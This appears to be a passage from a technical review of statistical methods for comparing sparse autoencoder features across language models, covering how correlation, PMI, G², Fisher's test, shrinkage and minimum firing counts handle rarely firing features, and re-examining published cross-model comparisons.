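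Neuroscientists used the same ratio for two decades under the name correlation index, counting two neurons' spikes as coincident if they fell within a short time window of each other. Cutts and Eglen (2014), in *Detecting Pairwise Correlations in Spike Trains*, showed that the index depends strongly on how often the neurons fire. It should be the same whenever a neuron is compared with itself, but with a window of 50 milliseconds on either side, it is about 100 for a simulated neuron that fires once every ten seconds and about 11 for one that fires once per second.

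They then tested 35 measures, including a new one of their own, on simulated spike trains without knowing which measure was which. They rejected 31, 25 of them because their values changed with the firing rate. This dependence had affected published results. In recordings from the retinas of young mutant mice, the correlation index fell with age, but the neurons were also firing more. With the new measure, correlations tended to rise with age. Comparing rare and common SAE features carries the same risk if the measure depends on the firing rate.

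Their replacement, the spike time tiling coefficient, uses the share *P*<sub>A</sub> of A's spikes that fall close to a spike of B, and the share *T*<sub>A</sub> of the recording that lies close to a spike of A, with *P*<sub>B</sub> and *T*<sub>B</sub> defined likewise:

$$\text{STTC} = \frac12\left(\frac{P_A-T_B}{1-P_A T_B}+\frac{P_B-T_A}{1-P_B T_A}\right)$$

If "close" means "on the same token", *T*<sub>A</sub> and *T*<sub>B</sub> are the firing rates. For rare features these are negligible, and the coefficient is the average of the two shares *k*/*n*<sub>A</sub> and *k*/*n*<sub>B</sub>. The single-firing pair again scores 1. A wider window would help if one model's feature fires one token later than its counterpart, but it would also match more unrelated firings by chance. Allowing a distance of one token in either direction triples the chance that two unrelated single firings match.

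The Pearson correlation of spike counts was one of four measures that passed Cutts and Eglen's main tests, but they ranked it below their own measure because it treats periods when both neurons are silent as agreement. This objection matters little for rare features, because adding more silent tokens hardly changes the Pearson correlation.

Another correction subtracts the expected value instead of dividing by it. Keil (2019) describes a general method for ecological indices, which subtracts the index's average under random placement and divides by its standard deviation. Applied to the co-firing count, this gives exactly phi times √(*N* − 1), or 1,000 for the single-firing pair and 800 for the 80-of-100 pair. The standardised score therefore has the same weakness as phi, and a score of 1,000 looks like overwhelming evidence even though it comes from a single co-firing.

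The affinity index α of Mainali and colleagues is the logarithm of the ratio between the odds that B fires where A fires and the odds that B fires elsewhere. They estimate it by maximum likelihood, holding the firing counts fixed, so that its value under independence is centred on zero for common and rare species (here, features) alike. The estimate becomes infinite whenever the rarer feature never fires without the other, and they then replace it with a cap of log(4*N*²), which is 29.0 for a million tokens. The single-firing pair and the contained pair both reach this cap, while the 80-of-100 pair gets about 12.2. The index removes the effect of prevalence, but its point estimate is least informative for the counts most common among rare features.

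Ecologists have also disputed whether the index is needed. A comment, *Simple null model analysis subsumes a new species co-occurrence index* (2022), argues that comparing the data with random placement makes it unnecessary. The rebuttal, *Null model analyses are not adequate to summarize strong associations*, replies that α measures how strong an association is. A comparison with random placement measures how surprising the data would be if there were no association. The two measures can therefore disagree, as when a strong association is based on a single event or a weak one is almost certain.

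### The log-likelihood ratio and Fisher's exact test

Significance tests measure how surprising a number of co-activations would be if the two features fired independently. The traditional chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table equals *N* times the square of phi, so its largest possible value is *N*. Two features that each fire only once, on the same token, reach that maximum. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, used chi-squared to rank pairs of adjacent words in a 31,777-word text from a Swiss bank. Eighteen pairs tied at 31,777, and 17 of them occurred only once.

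Several of those pairs were real expressions, such as "wood pulp" and "window frames". The statistic could not separate these from accidental pairs, and it ranked all of the pairs above "mineral water", which occurred ten times.

Dunning's alternative compares how well two models explain the counts. In one, B fires at the same rate everywhere. In the other, it has one rate where A fires and another where A is silent. Twice the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods is the statistic *G*². With *O* for the observed count in each of the table's four cells and *E* for the count expected under independence,

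$$G^2 = 2\sum_{\text{cells}} O \ln\frac{O}{E}$$

PMI uses the ratio of observed to expected counts in one cell, regardless of how many observations produced it. *G*² multiplies the logarithm of each ratio by the observed count. It is about 30 for the single-firing pair and 1,469 for the 80-of-100 pair, which reverses PMI's ordering. In Dunning's ranking by *G*², frequent combinations such as "the Swiss", "can be" and "previous year" were at the top, and "mineral water" was fourth.

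*G*² is a poor measure of similarity, however. *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (Moore, 2004) shows that it equals 2*N* times the average mutual information of the two events, so it doubles when the sample doubles and the proportions stay the same. Weakly related features can therefore have a high *G*² if their counts are large. For example, two features might each fire on 100,000 of a million tokens and co-fire on 14,000, where independence would give 10,000. Their phi is 0.04, but their *G*² is about 1,800, higher than that of the 80-of-100 pair. A search for the highest *G*² would tend to match features with frequent, loosely related partners.

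Researchers often convert *G*² into a probability with a chi-squared table. For the single-firing pair, this gives about 5 in 100 million, although the true probability is 1 in a million. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. With the firing counts fixed and B's firings placed at random, the probability of exactly *k* co-firings is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n_A}{k}\binom{N-n_A}{n_B-k}}{\binom{N}{n_B}}$$

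The test adds up this probability for the observed count and all larger ones. For the 80-of-100 pair, the result is about 2 × 10<sup>−320</sup>, so small that software should compute its logarithm. The exact test is fast enough even for large searches. Moore used it to estimate how many word pairs would arise by chance in a corpus of 500,000 sentence pairs. This took 67 minutes, compared with 57 minutes for an approximation based on likelihood ratios.

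If two features each fire once in a million tokens, the probability that they fire on the same token by chance is 1 in a million. That is not significant after correcting for the number of candidate pairs, which is 268 million for two dictionaries of 16,384 features. If both features fire exactly twice and on the same two tokens, the probability is 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, which remains significant after the same correction. But the test assumes that firings are independent, so the small probability means little if both shared firings come from one repeated sentence.

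Moore suggests a better way to account for the search. In his English-French sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament, 17,379 English words and 22,512 French words each occurred once. Random placement would put about 783 English-French word pairs from this group in the same sentence pair. He observed 19,312, and concluded that only about 4 percent of such coincidences were due to chance. Dividing the number of pairs expected by chance above a cutoff by the number observed above it estimates this share for any measure and any cutoff.

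This method addresses the single-firing problem for a group of pairs rather than for one pair. In the earlier example with 22,500 tokens, chance alone would produce about 119 perfect single-firing pairs. If a comparison found 1,000, about 88 percent would be non-random, assuming all positions are equally likely, as Moore's calculation does. But a long sentence has room for more rare words than a short one, and SAE features also concentrate on certain tokens. If half of all single firings fell on 1 percent of tokens, chance would produce about 3,000 perfect pairs, more than enough to explain the 1,000.

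### The four pairs side by side

| Measure | Single-firing pair | 80-of-100 pair | Dominant-activation pair | Contained pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Pearson after log(1 + *a*) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Spearman, tau-b, phi | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Dice | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Spike time tiling (same token) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
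| Overlap | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| PMI (bits) | 19.9 | 13.0 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| Affinity α | 29.0 (cap) | 12.2 | 6.0 | 29.0 (cap) |
| *G*² | 30 | 1,469 | 10 | 467 |
| Fisher's exact probability | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−320</sup> | 0.0025 | 4 × 10<sup>−102</sup> |

The single-firing pair has the highest score, alone or in a tie, on every measure in the table except the two significance tests, *G*² and Fisher's test. Measures based on ranks or counts remove the dominant-activation pair from the top of the list.

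Which similarity measure to use depends on the claim. Phi, Dice and Jaccard each suit the claim that two models have the same feature, because they fall with every firing that is not shared. For the claim that one feature is part of another, the appropriate measure is the share of the narrower feature's firings on which the broader one also fires. The overlap coefficient equals this share but does not identify the narrower feature. The Pearson correlation suits claims that also cover activation strength, provided the effective firing count is not close to 1. PMI and α measure how far co-firing exceeds chance, and either can be high even when two features mostly fire on different tokens.

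*G*² and Fisher's test assess only whether chance could explain a pair's co-firing, so they work better as filters than as scores. A researcher can use them to discard pairs that could be accidental, then rank the rest by phi. Another option is to report phi with the co-firing count and the exact interval for the shared proportion. For the single-firing pair, that interval starts at 0.025, which reflects how little evidence one co-firing provides.

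If two features each fire only once in the sample, on the same token, their four co-activation counts are the same whether the match is real or accidental, so no measure computed from those counts can distinguish the two cases. Activation strengths don't help either, because each feature has only one activation in the sample and nothing to compare it with.

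## Excluding or down-weighting rarely firing features

Changing the similarity measure does not solve the problem of features that fire only once, so researchers often exclude the rarest features or give them less weight. Researchers who exclude features need a rule for which ones are too rare.

### Firing rate or firing count

The standard error depends on the number of firings, but a cut-off based on firing rate requires a different number of firings in each sample size. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 requires only 3 firings in a sample of 30,000 tokens, so it keeps features whose estimates are nearly worthless. In a sample of 10 million tokens, it requires 1,000 firings, so it excludes a feature that fires on 1 in 50,000 tokens, even though about 200 firings are enough for a good estimate. A minimum firing count requires the same amount of evidence in every sample, and more features can meet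 it as the sample grows.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature that responds to a raised hemidiaphragm and fires on 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03 percent. Its description predicts where it fires with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.97, which makes it one of the most interpretable features in the dictionary. Excluding features that fire on fewer than 0.1 percent of samples would remove it, but requiring at least 100 firings would keep it.

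Rate cut-offs are also unstable in short samples. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four models and counted a feature as used by a model if it fired there on at least 0.1 percent of tokens, which is 20 firings in a sample of 20,000 tokens. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22 percent of the features that had seemed specific to one model still did. Another 36 percent were shared, and 42 percent fell below the cut-off in every model. A feature with a true rate near 0.1 percent meets the cut-off about half the time, so which models appear to use it depends partly on chance.

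Several recent studies set a minimum count, because their measurements need enough firings:

- Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, require 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens. Their dictionaries have 8,192 features. With 64 active features per token, 97 percent of the dictionary passes, but with 256 only 21 percent does. The average feature in the second case fires on 1 in 32 tokens, so the sample is long enough, and most of the dictionary is simply silent or nearly so.
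- *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies SAEs for image models, uses a minimum rate of 20 divided by the number of images. Each image has 16 patches, so this always amounts to about 320 firings.
- *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) keeps the 1,000 most often active features in each layer. This gives every layer the same number of features, but the thousandth feature may have far more firings in one layer than in another.

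### Dead features

Many SAE releases report how many of their features are "dead". Their definitions could be used as a filter, but they differ. Templeton et al. call a feature dead if it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens at the end of training. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which trains JumpReLU SAEs, sets the limit at a rate of 1 in 10 million tokens and measures it on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. One firing in that sample is just below the limit, so a feature must fire at least twice to count as alive. He et al. look for features that don't fire in 100,000 tokens.

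Researchers use these definitions to monitor or improve training. He and colleagues use the share of silent features to detect problems early, such as an overly strict sparsity limit. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a feature as dead when it has not been among the *k* strongest for 5 million inputs, then adds a term to the training loss meant to revive it.

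None of these limits makes a correlation reliable. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens is alive by the definition of Templeton and colleagues, but its correlations in that sample all depend on one token. The "dead" features in *SynthSAEBench* still fire occasionally, but much less often than its limit requires. Removing only the features that never fire in the sample leaves in those that fire once.

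Some definitions of live features use weights instead of firings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1, which excludes features whose weights have collapsed to zero. In the SAEs of Dooms and Wilhelm, however, dead features have the highest similarity, because each feature's encoder and decoder start out identical and a feature that never fires stays close to its starting point. A threshold on this similarity therefore does not carry over from one training method to another.

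### One side or both

Each correlation involves two features, so a researcher can set a minimum firing count for the first model's features, the candidates in the second model, or both. For phi, a minimum on one side is enough to prevent false matches with features that fire only once. If A fires 100 times and B fires once, phi cannot exceed about √(1/100), or 0.1. For phi to reach 0.7, B must fire at least 49 percent as often as A.

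However, if a minimum firing count applies to only one model, match rates are meaningful only for that model's features. Suppose the first model's features must fire at least 100 times to be included, but the second model's features have no minimum. A feature of the second model that fires 5 times can then have a phi of at most 0.22 with any included feature of the first. Its real counterpart probably also fires about 5 times, so the filter has removed it, and the first model appears to lack the feature.

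Using the same minimum firing count for features and their candidate counterparts causes a smaller problem. If both minimums are 10, a feature that fires 10 times loses a real counterpart that happens to fire 9 times. The researcher can avoid this by setting the candidates' minimum at slightly less than half of the features' minimum. At a phi threshold of 0.7, this excludes only candidates that could not have reached the threshold.

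A single dominant activation can push the Pearson correlation above the bound of 0.1. Suppose A fires 100 times, once with strength 50 and 99 times with strength 1. A candidate that fires only on the strong token has a correlation of 0.98 with A. As with any nested pair, the limit is the square root of the strong token's share of A's summed squared activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) derives the same limit for a feature that splits into several narrower ones.

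Less extreme activations also raise the limit. If A's activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, the strongest of 100 firings accounts for about 14 percent of the sum of squared activations on average, so a candidate that fires once can reach a correlation of about 0.38. A researcher who uses Pearson correlation should therefore also set a minimum effective firing count. With a minimum of 5, no candidate that fires once can reach 0.7.

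### Counting on separate tokens

Applying a minimum firing count to the same tokens used to estimate correlations favours pairs that co-fired more than usual by chance. Suppose feature A fires 10 times, and feature B fires on each of those tokens with probability 0.8 and on other tokens twice on average. B's expected count is 10, and it reaches a minimum of 10 in about 60 percent of samples. Because each co-firing adds to B's count, B is more likely to reach the minimum in samples where it co-fired with A more than usual. In the samples where it does, B fires on an average of 0.86 of A's tokens instead of 0.80.

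This problem is worse when features fire in bursts. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) mentions a feature that fires on more than 50 positions of one text sequence and on no positions of another. This feature would meet a minimum of 50 firings from that one sequence alone, and if an unrelated feature happened to fire alongside it there, the two could be falsely matched.

Selecting features on one set of documents and correlating them on another avoids this bias. Suvorikova and colleagues use separate documents in this way to group features before comparing them. The standard error still depends on how often each feature fires in the second set. If a selected feature fires only twice there, the researcher should report the estimate as very uncertain rather than drop the feature, because dropping it would reintroduce the bias.

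### Weighting features

Comparisons are often summarized by the average best-match correlation, which counts every feature equally. Weighting each feature by its firing count reduces the influence of rare features without removing them, but the result is then an average over firings rather than over features.

Suppose a dictionary has 100 features that fire 10,000 times each and 10,000 features that fire 10 times each. The average best match is 0.8 for the common features and 0.3 for the rare ones. The unweighted average is 0.30, which describes a typical feature, while weighting features by their number of firings gives 0.75, which describes a typical firing. Capping the weights at 64 firings gives 0.33, because the common features no longer dominate the average, though features with more firings, which are better measured, still count for more.

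Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its *energy*, the average of its squared activations. They use optimal transport to compare SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. This method moves the energy of one dictionary's features to the features of the other, with a smaller penalty for moves between features with more similar activations. The total penalty measures how much the dictionaries differ.

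Across three models and two dictionary sizes, the features that held the lowest 10 percent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 percent of that cost, while those that held the highest 50 percent accounted for only 16 to 29 percent. Energy weighting therefore doesn't completely hide the weaker features. However, these figures have no confidence intervals, and a low-energy feature isn't necessarily rare, since it may fire often but weakly.

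The choice of weights can also determine whether researchers detect an effect. In a smaller experiment, Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether SAEs from different seeds differ more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 0.001 with equal weights (the confidence interval included zero) and 0.026 with energy weights (the interval was 0.023 to 0.029). Every feature fired in hundreds of documents, so rare firing does not explain the discrepancy.

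Weighting features by energy is a poor way to reduce the influence of unreliable estimates. A feature that fires 49 times with strength 1 and once with strength 50 has 51 times the energy of a feature that fires 50 times with strength 1, because of the one strong firing. The first feature's effective firing count is only 1.04, so weighting by that count would give it almost no influence.

### Shrinking estimates towards a background value

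Another option is to pull each estimate towards a background value, most strongly when there are few firings. Take the share of A's firings on which B also fires, and use a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution to describe which shares are plausible before seeing the data. Its mean is 0.05, and it has the same effect as adding 10 firings of A to the data, of which half a firing was shared. After *k* co-firings in *n* firings, the estimate is

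$$\tilde q = \frac{k+0.5}{n+10}$$

| Result | Observed share | Shrunken share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The pair with 80 co-firings in 100 firings now ranks above the pair that co-fired on its only firing. At a threshold of 0.7, a pair that always co-fires passes once it has 22 firings, and a pair that co-fires 80 percent of the time passes at 65. For features that fire in bursts, the researcher should count documents instead of tokens. Phi can be shrunk by shrinking each feature's share of co-firings and taking the geometric mean of the two shares.

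If the prior is realistic, shrinkage also accounts for the search across candidates, because the same prior applies to each one. This prior may be too sceptical, because it puts the probability of a share above 0.7 at about 2 in a million. At that rate, only about 4 percent of features would have such a partner among 16,384 candidates. A researcher could instead fit the prior to features with many firings, but this assumes that rare features have matches about as often as common ones.

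Shrinkage is useful for ranking pairs but unsuitable for comparing rare features with common ones. Suppose every feature has a partner with a true share of 0.9. The average shrunken share would be 0.89 for features with 1,000 firings and 0.25 for features with 3, so the prior alone would make the rare features look much less shared.

### Reporting results by firing-rate band

Reporting results separately for each range of firing rates lets readers see whether a result depends on the rare features. Peng and colleagues sorted the features of each dictionary into up to ten bands by how often they fired strongly. For each band, they reported the share of features with a match in every larger dictionary for the same model.

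They also found that a randomly chosen matched feature fires more often than a randomly chosen unmatched one with a probability between 0.80 and 0.92 for dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 features, where 0.5 would mean no relation. They matched features by decoder direction, so the similarity scores did not depend on how many firings the sample contained.

In a sample of 100,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues found that 59 percent of their dictionary's features fired on fewer than 0.1 percent of tokens in all four models. A study that dropped every feature below that rate would have omitted most of the dictionary. These rare features had a median correlation between models of 0.82, compared with 0.91 for the features that all four models used. But the training method encouraged the models to share features, so the high correlation for rare features may not hold for separately trained dictionaries.

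Each band also needs its own baseline for chance. Ognev and colleagues randomly re-paired features with similar firing rates and found correlations of about zero. This baseline suits a shared dictionary, in which each feature's counterpart is known in advance. If counterparts are instead found by searching for the best match, the baseline must include that search. One way is to pair one model's activations with the other model's activations on different texts, then find the best matches again.

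Matching features by firing rate helps when the question is about something other than rarity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups of features that fire at different rates, pairing features of similar frequency rank across the groups. When the ranks within a pair could differ by at most five percentile points, 55 percent of the possible pairs remained, and the difference in accuracy between the groups grew from 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Frequency therefore did not explain the difference, though matching excluded nearly half of the first group.

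A simpler check is to compare the distributions of firing rates. Levinson did this over 35 million tokens for the two GPT-2 SAEs whose average phi he compared. The SAE with the lower average had no extra tail of features that almost never fire, so such features could not explain its lower phi.

### What exclusion costs

Requiring each feature to fire at least 10 times removes most false matches, but not those caused by bursts or repeated text. It also removes many features that are by-products of training, such as those in the uninterpretable cluster that Bricken and colleagues reported.

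The share of features that a minimum firing count excludes depends on the sample length. If firing rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, requiring at least 10 firings keeps about a third of the features in a sample of 22,500 tokens, about three quarters in 1 million tokens, and nearly all in 10 million. A result from the shortest sample describes only common features, even if researchers present it as describing the whole dictionary.

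The excluded features may be the ones researchers most want to study. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in their 1-million-feature dictionary and eleven more specific ones in their 34-million-feature dictionary. The two larger of their three dictionaries also contained a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

They examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) to see which had their own feature. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so this frequency was slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens.

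A feature that fires only on such a concept would fire less than once, on average, in 10 million tokens. Observing it 10 times would take more than 120 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If this relation holds, the sample has to grow in proportion to the dictionary, or a minimum count will exclude an increasing share of the specific concepts that larger dictionaries add.

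These frequencies only roughly indicate firing rates. Templeton and colleagues counted occurrences of a word, so their count for "lead" includes the verb as well as the metal. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other landmarks, so it fires more often than the bridge is mentioned. A model can also represent a rare concept by combining several common features, in which case excluding rare features loses less information.

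Whatever the cut-off, the results should show how many features were excluded. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, 3,000 of them fire often enough to test, and 1,800 of those have a match. The match rate is 60 percent of the tested features but 18 percent of the dictionary. If the test makes no errors, the true match rate for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 18 to 88 percent, depending on how many of the 7,000 untested features have a match. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with 256 active features per token, 3.4 percent of all features recurred across seeds, compared with about 16 percent of those that passed the minimum count.

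### Very dense features

Some researchers also want to exclude features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. A limit on the firing rate makes sense here because these features fire often enough for a precise estimate, and the concern is instead what they represent.

However, dense features seem to reflect something in the model's activations, not just training errors. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of dense features from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense features. Besides features for position, they found some that promote words with a particular first letter and some that affect the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. Excluding all dense features would omit information that models use.

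A high correlation between dense features can reflect a real similarity between two models without showing that they share more specific concepts. For example, two features that track position in a sentence will correlate in any pair of models that keep track of sentence boundaries. Dense features therefore belong in a separate frequency band. They can also dominate averages weighted by firing frequency. If 50 dense features each fire on 30 percent of tokens and the average token has 50 active features, those dense features account for 30 percent of all firings.

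A low correlation can be misleading too. Sun and colleagues found that many dense features form pairs with opposite directions that each represent a single axis. Some of these pairs seem to separate whatever topics a particular text contains. Strengthening one side of such a pair usually moved the model's continuation towards one of the text's topics. A language model judged 2 to 5 percent of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent unclear when the examples came from other texts.

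Two models could therefore both have such a pair but assign the topics to opposite sides in different texts. The features would then correlate strongly within each text, but the positive and negative correlations would cancel out over the whole sample. To detect this, a researcher could subtract one feature of the pair from the other and correlate the result text by text.

Whether a dictionary contains dense features also depends on its training. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the suite was trained with a penalty that prevented high-frequency features from forming. If researchers match Gemma Scope 2 against a suite trained without such a penalty, the other suite's dense features may have no counterpart, even if both models represent the same information.

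## What published cross-model comparisons measured

Studies that match features by activation have used samples of 4,000 to 41 million tokens. A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens would fire about 400 times in the largest sample and probably not at all in the smallest. Two studies can therefore report similar averages based on very different amounts of evidence.

### The first comparisons

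In 2023, Bricken and colleagues correlated the features of two one-layer Transformers over 41 million tokens. A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens would be expected to fire about 410 times in that sample, which is enough for a good estimate even if the firings are moderately clustered. Low counts matter only for extremely rare features, such as one that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens and would be expected to fire about four times.

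Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 neurons across seeds using 100 million tokens. Each neuron has a nonzero output on practically every token, so low counts are not a concern. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, 1 to 5 percent of the neurons recurred across seeds. Later studies applied the same procedure to SAE features, which are inactive on almost all tokens, and used samples of at most 1 million tokens.

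### Pythia and Mamba on 1 million tokens

Wang and colleagues matched Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, using ReLU SAEs with 24,576 features at every layer. For reference, they also compared two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and two sets of SAEs trained from different seeds on the same Pythia model. They repeated all three comparisons under other settings. The table gives the mean best-match correlation.

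| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia seeds | Two SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Twice the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |
| Computer code instead of web text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |

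These figures come from the version published at ICLR 2025. The October 2024 preprint gives 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 for the main experiment because it used a different text collection.

In the main experiment, more than 55 percent of Pythia features had a best match above 0.7 in Mamba, and more than 25 percent had one above 0.95. Chance matches between independently firing features cannot explain so many. If a tenth of the features on each side fired exactly once, on random tokens, about 6 percent of those in Pythia, or 0.6 percent of all Pythia features, would have a perfect match by chance. If half of the single firings fell on 1 percent of the tokens, the share would rise to about 5 percent of all Pythia features, still far below 25 percent.

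An error of that size could still matter for the smaller differences. The mean for Mamba is only 0.044 below the mean for a second Pythia model, and moving 5 percent of features from a correlation near 0 to 1 changes a mean by 0.05. Accidental matches would raise both means, but not equally, because a Pythia feature has 589,824 candidates in Mamba's 24 layers and half as many in another Pythia model's 12 layers. But the search from Mamba to Pythia had fewer candidates and a higher mean, 0.74, so the number of candidates is not the main influence. The team attributes the higher mean to Mamba having more layers with simple features.

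They also subtracted each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature in the second Pythia model from its highest correlation with any feature in Mamba. The difference was between -0.05 and 0.05 for more than 60 percent of features, and they concluded that these features persist when the architecture changes. That conclusion is reasonable for features that fire many times. But a feature that fires only once can have a highest correlation of 1 in both comparisons, whether the matches are real or accidental, and the difference is then zero.

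### The random baseline

The highest of 589,824 correlations will be above zero even if nothing matches. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues matched the Pythia features with an SAE that had random weights and as many features as the Mamba SAE. They kept only its *K* strongest activations on each token so that it was equally sparse. They repeated this 16 times, fitted a normal distribution to the 16 means, and found a probability below 1 percent that a random SAE's mean would exceed 0.196. The observed mean was 0.681.

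However, keeping *K* features per token fixes only the average firing rate, so individual features could have very different rates in the random SAE and in the trained one. If *K* is 50, the average feature fires about 2,000 times in 1 million tokens. If every random feature fired about that often, none could have a phi above about 0.02 with a Pythia feature that fires once. But a trained Mamba dictionary can contain features that fire once, and any that fired on the same token as the Pythia feature would have a phi of 1 with it. The baseline would then miss the accidental matches that rare features produce.

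Real random SAEs are unlikely to be this uniform. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so some random features may fire constantly and others hardly ever. The paper does not compare the firing rates of individual features in the two dictionaries, so it is unclear how closely the baseline matches the rarely firing features.

In another respect, the baseline is strict, because the random SAE still processes Mamba's real activations. These carry information about the current token, so some of the random SAE's correlations with Pythia features reflect shared information rather than chance.

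The test also uses only the mean, which a small share of very high correlations barely changes. If 1 percent of Pythia's 294,912 features had a best match of 1 in the baseline and the rest averaged 0.14, there would be almost 3,000 false perfect matches, but the mean would rise only from 0.140 to 0.149. Theשare of baseline features whose best match exceeds 0.7 and 0.95, reported separately for each range of firing counts, would be more informative.

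### Sparsity and single tokens

When Wang and colleagues quadrupled the sparsity penalty, the mean for Pythia and Mamba rose from 0.673 to 0.720. Low firing counts may have contributed to the rise, because a stronger penalty makes features fire less often. But a stronger penalty also removes weak firings, on which two dictionaries probably disagree most, and removing them would raise the correlations of real matches. The means alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

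The experiment with twice as many features tests whether rarer firing raises correlations, because the average firing rate roughly halves if the number of active features per token stays about the same. The mean correlation rose by 0.020 for Mamba and 0.008 for the second Pythia model, but fell by 0.011 for the second set of SAEs. If rarer firing alone pushed correlations up, all three should have risen. The test is only partial because a wider dictionary also contains different features, some of which may be harder to reproduce.

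The team inspected matched pairs by hand and found that those with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to individual tokens, such as a word, a suffix, a punctuation mark or a digit. Most pairs for more complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with a best-match correlation below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o then rated the complexity of each feature from its ten most activating samples, and simpler features again had higher best-match correlations. These ratings are rough, since they shared only 29 percent of their variance with human experts' ratings on the 64 features that both rated.

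Many of the matches with correlations near 1 must be well measured, since punctuation marks and digits occur thousands of times in 1 million tokens. Others may not be, because a feature that fired only once or twice would look like a single-token feature whatever it represents. Even the well-measured matches reveal little about what the models learned, since SAEs also find single-token features in models with random weights.

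The link between complexity and correlation also makes low correlations hard to interpret. Two features can have only a moderate correlation because they respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. For this reason, the team could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

### Shorter samples and four filters

Lan and colleagues used much shorter samples:

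| Models | Features per dictionary | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 30,000 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 22,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 22,500 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 65,536 and 32,768 | 10,000 |

The SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 features active per token, so the average feature fires about 15 times in 30,000 tokens. Most features probably fire less often, because a few very active ones raise the average.

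They required pairs to share a keyword, excluded "non-concept" tokens such as punctuation and padding, and dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1. For their main results, they also dropped many-to-one pairs.

About 20 percent of the pairs typically remained. The share ranged from 6 to 23 percent across layers for the Pythia models and from 8 to 28 percent for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 2B. It was 7 percent for the Llama models, which were compared at a single layer.

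None of these filters sets a minimum firing count, and the correlation threshold is too low to exclude features that rarely fire. Two features that each fire five times and share one token have a phi of 0.2. If a tenth of the 32,768 candidates fired five times on random tokens, a feature with five firings would have a 93 percent chance of reaching a phi of at least 0.2 with one or more of them, so almost any rare feature would pass the correlation filter.

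The one-to-one filter helps more. Suppose several features in each dictionary fire only once, all on the same token. Every correlation between the two groups is 1, and if ties go to the same candidate, all of the features in the first group have the same best match. The filter then keeps at most one pair for that token. In the Pythia comparison, assume that a tenth of the features fire once and that half of those firings fall on 1 percent of the tokens. About 1,700 features would then have an accidental perfect match, but the filter would keep only about 400 pairs.

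When the team matched layer 1 of the two Pythia models, 23,600 pairs passed the filter for non-concept tokens, and keeping only one-to-one pairs reduced these to 7,553. Rare firings may not be the cause, since features without a real counterpart can also be matched to the same partner.

### How well the paired features line up

Lan and colleagues used correlations mainly to pair the features. Their main results are scores, such as SVCCA, for how similar the paired features' decoder directions are. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. For the Llama models, SVCCA was 0.30 and the mean activation correlation was 0.66.

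A high SVCCA score is evidence that many of the pairs are correct. If some pairs were unrelated and the rest lined up perfectly, the score would fall roughly in proportion to the share of unrelated pairs. A score of 0.70 would then mean that at most about 30 percent of the pairs were unrelated.

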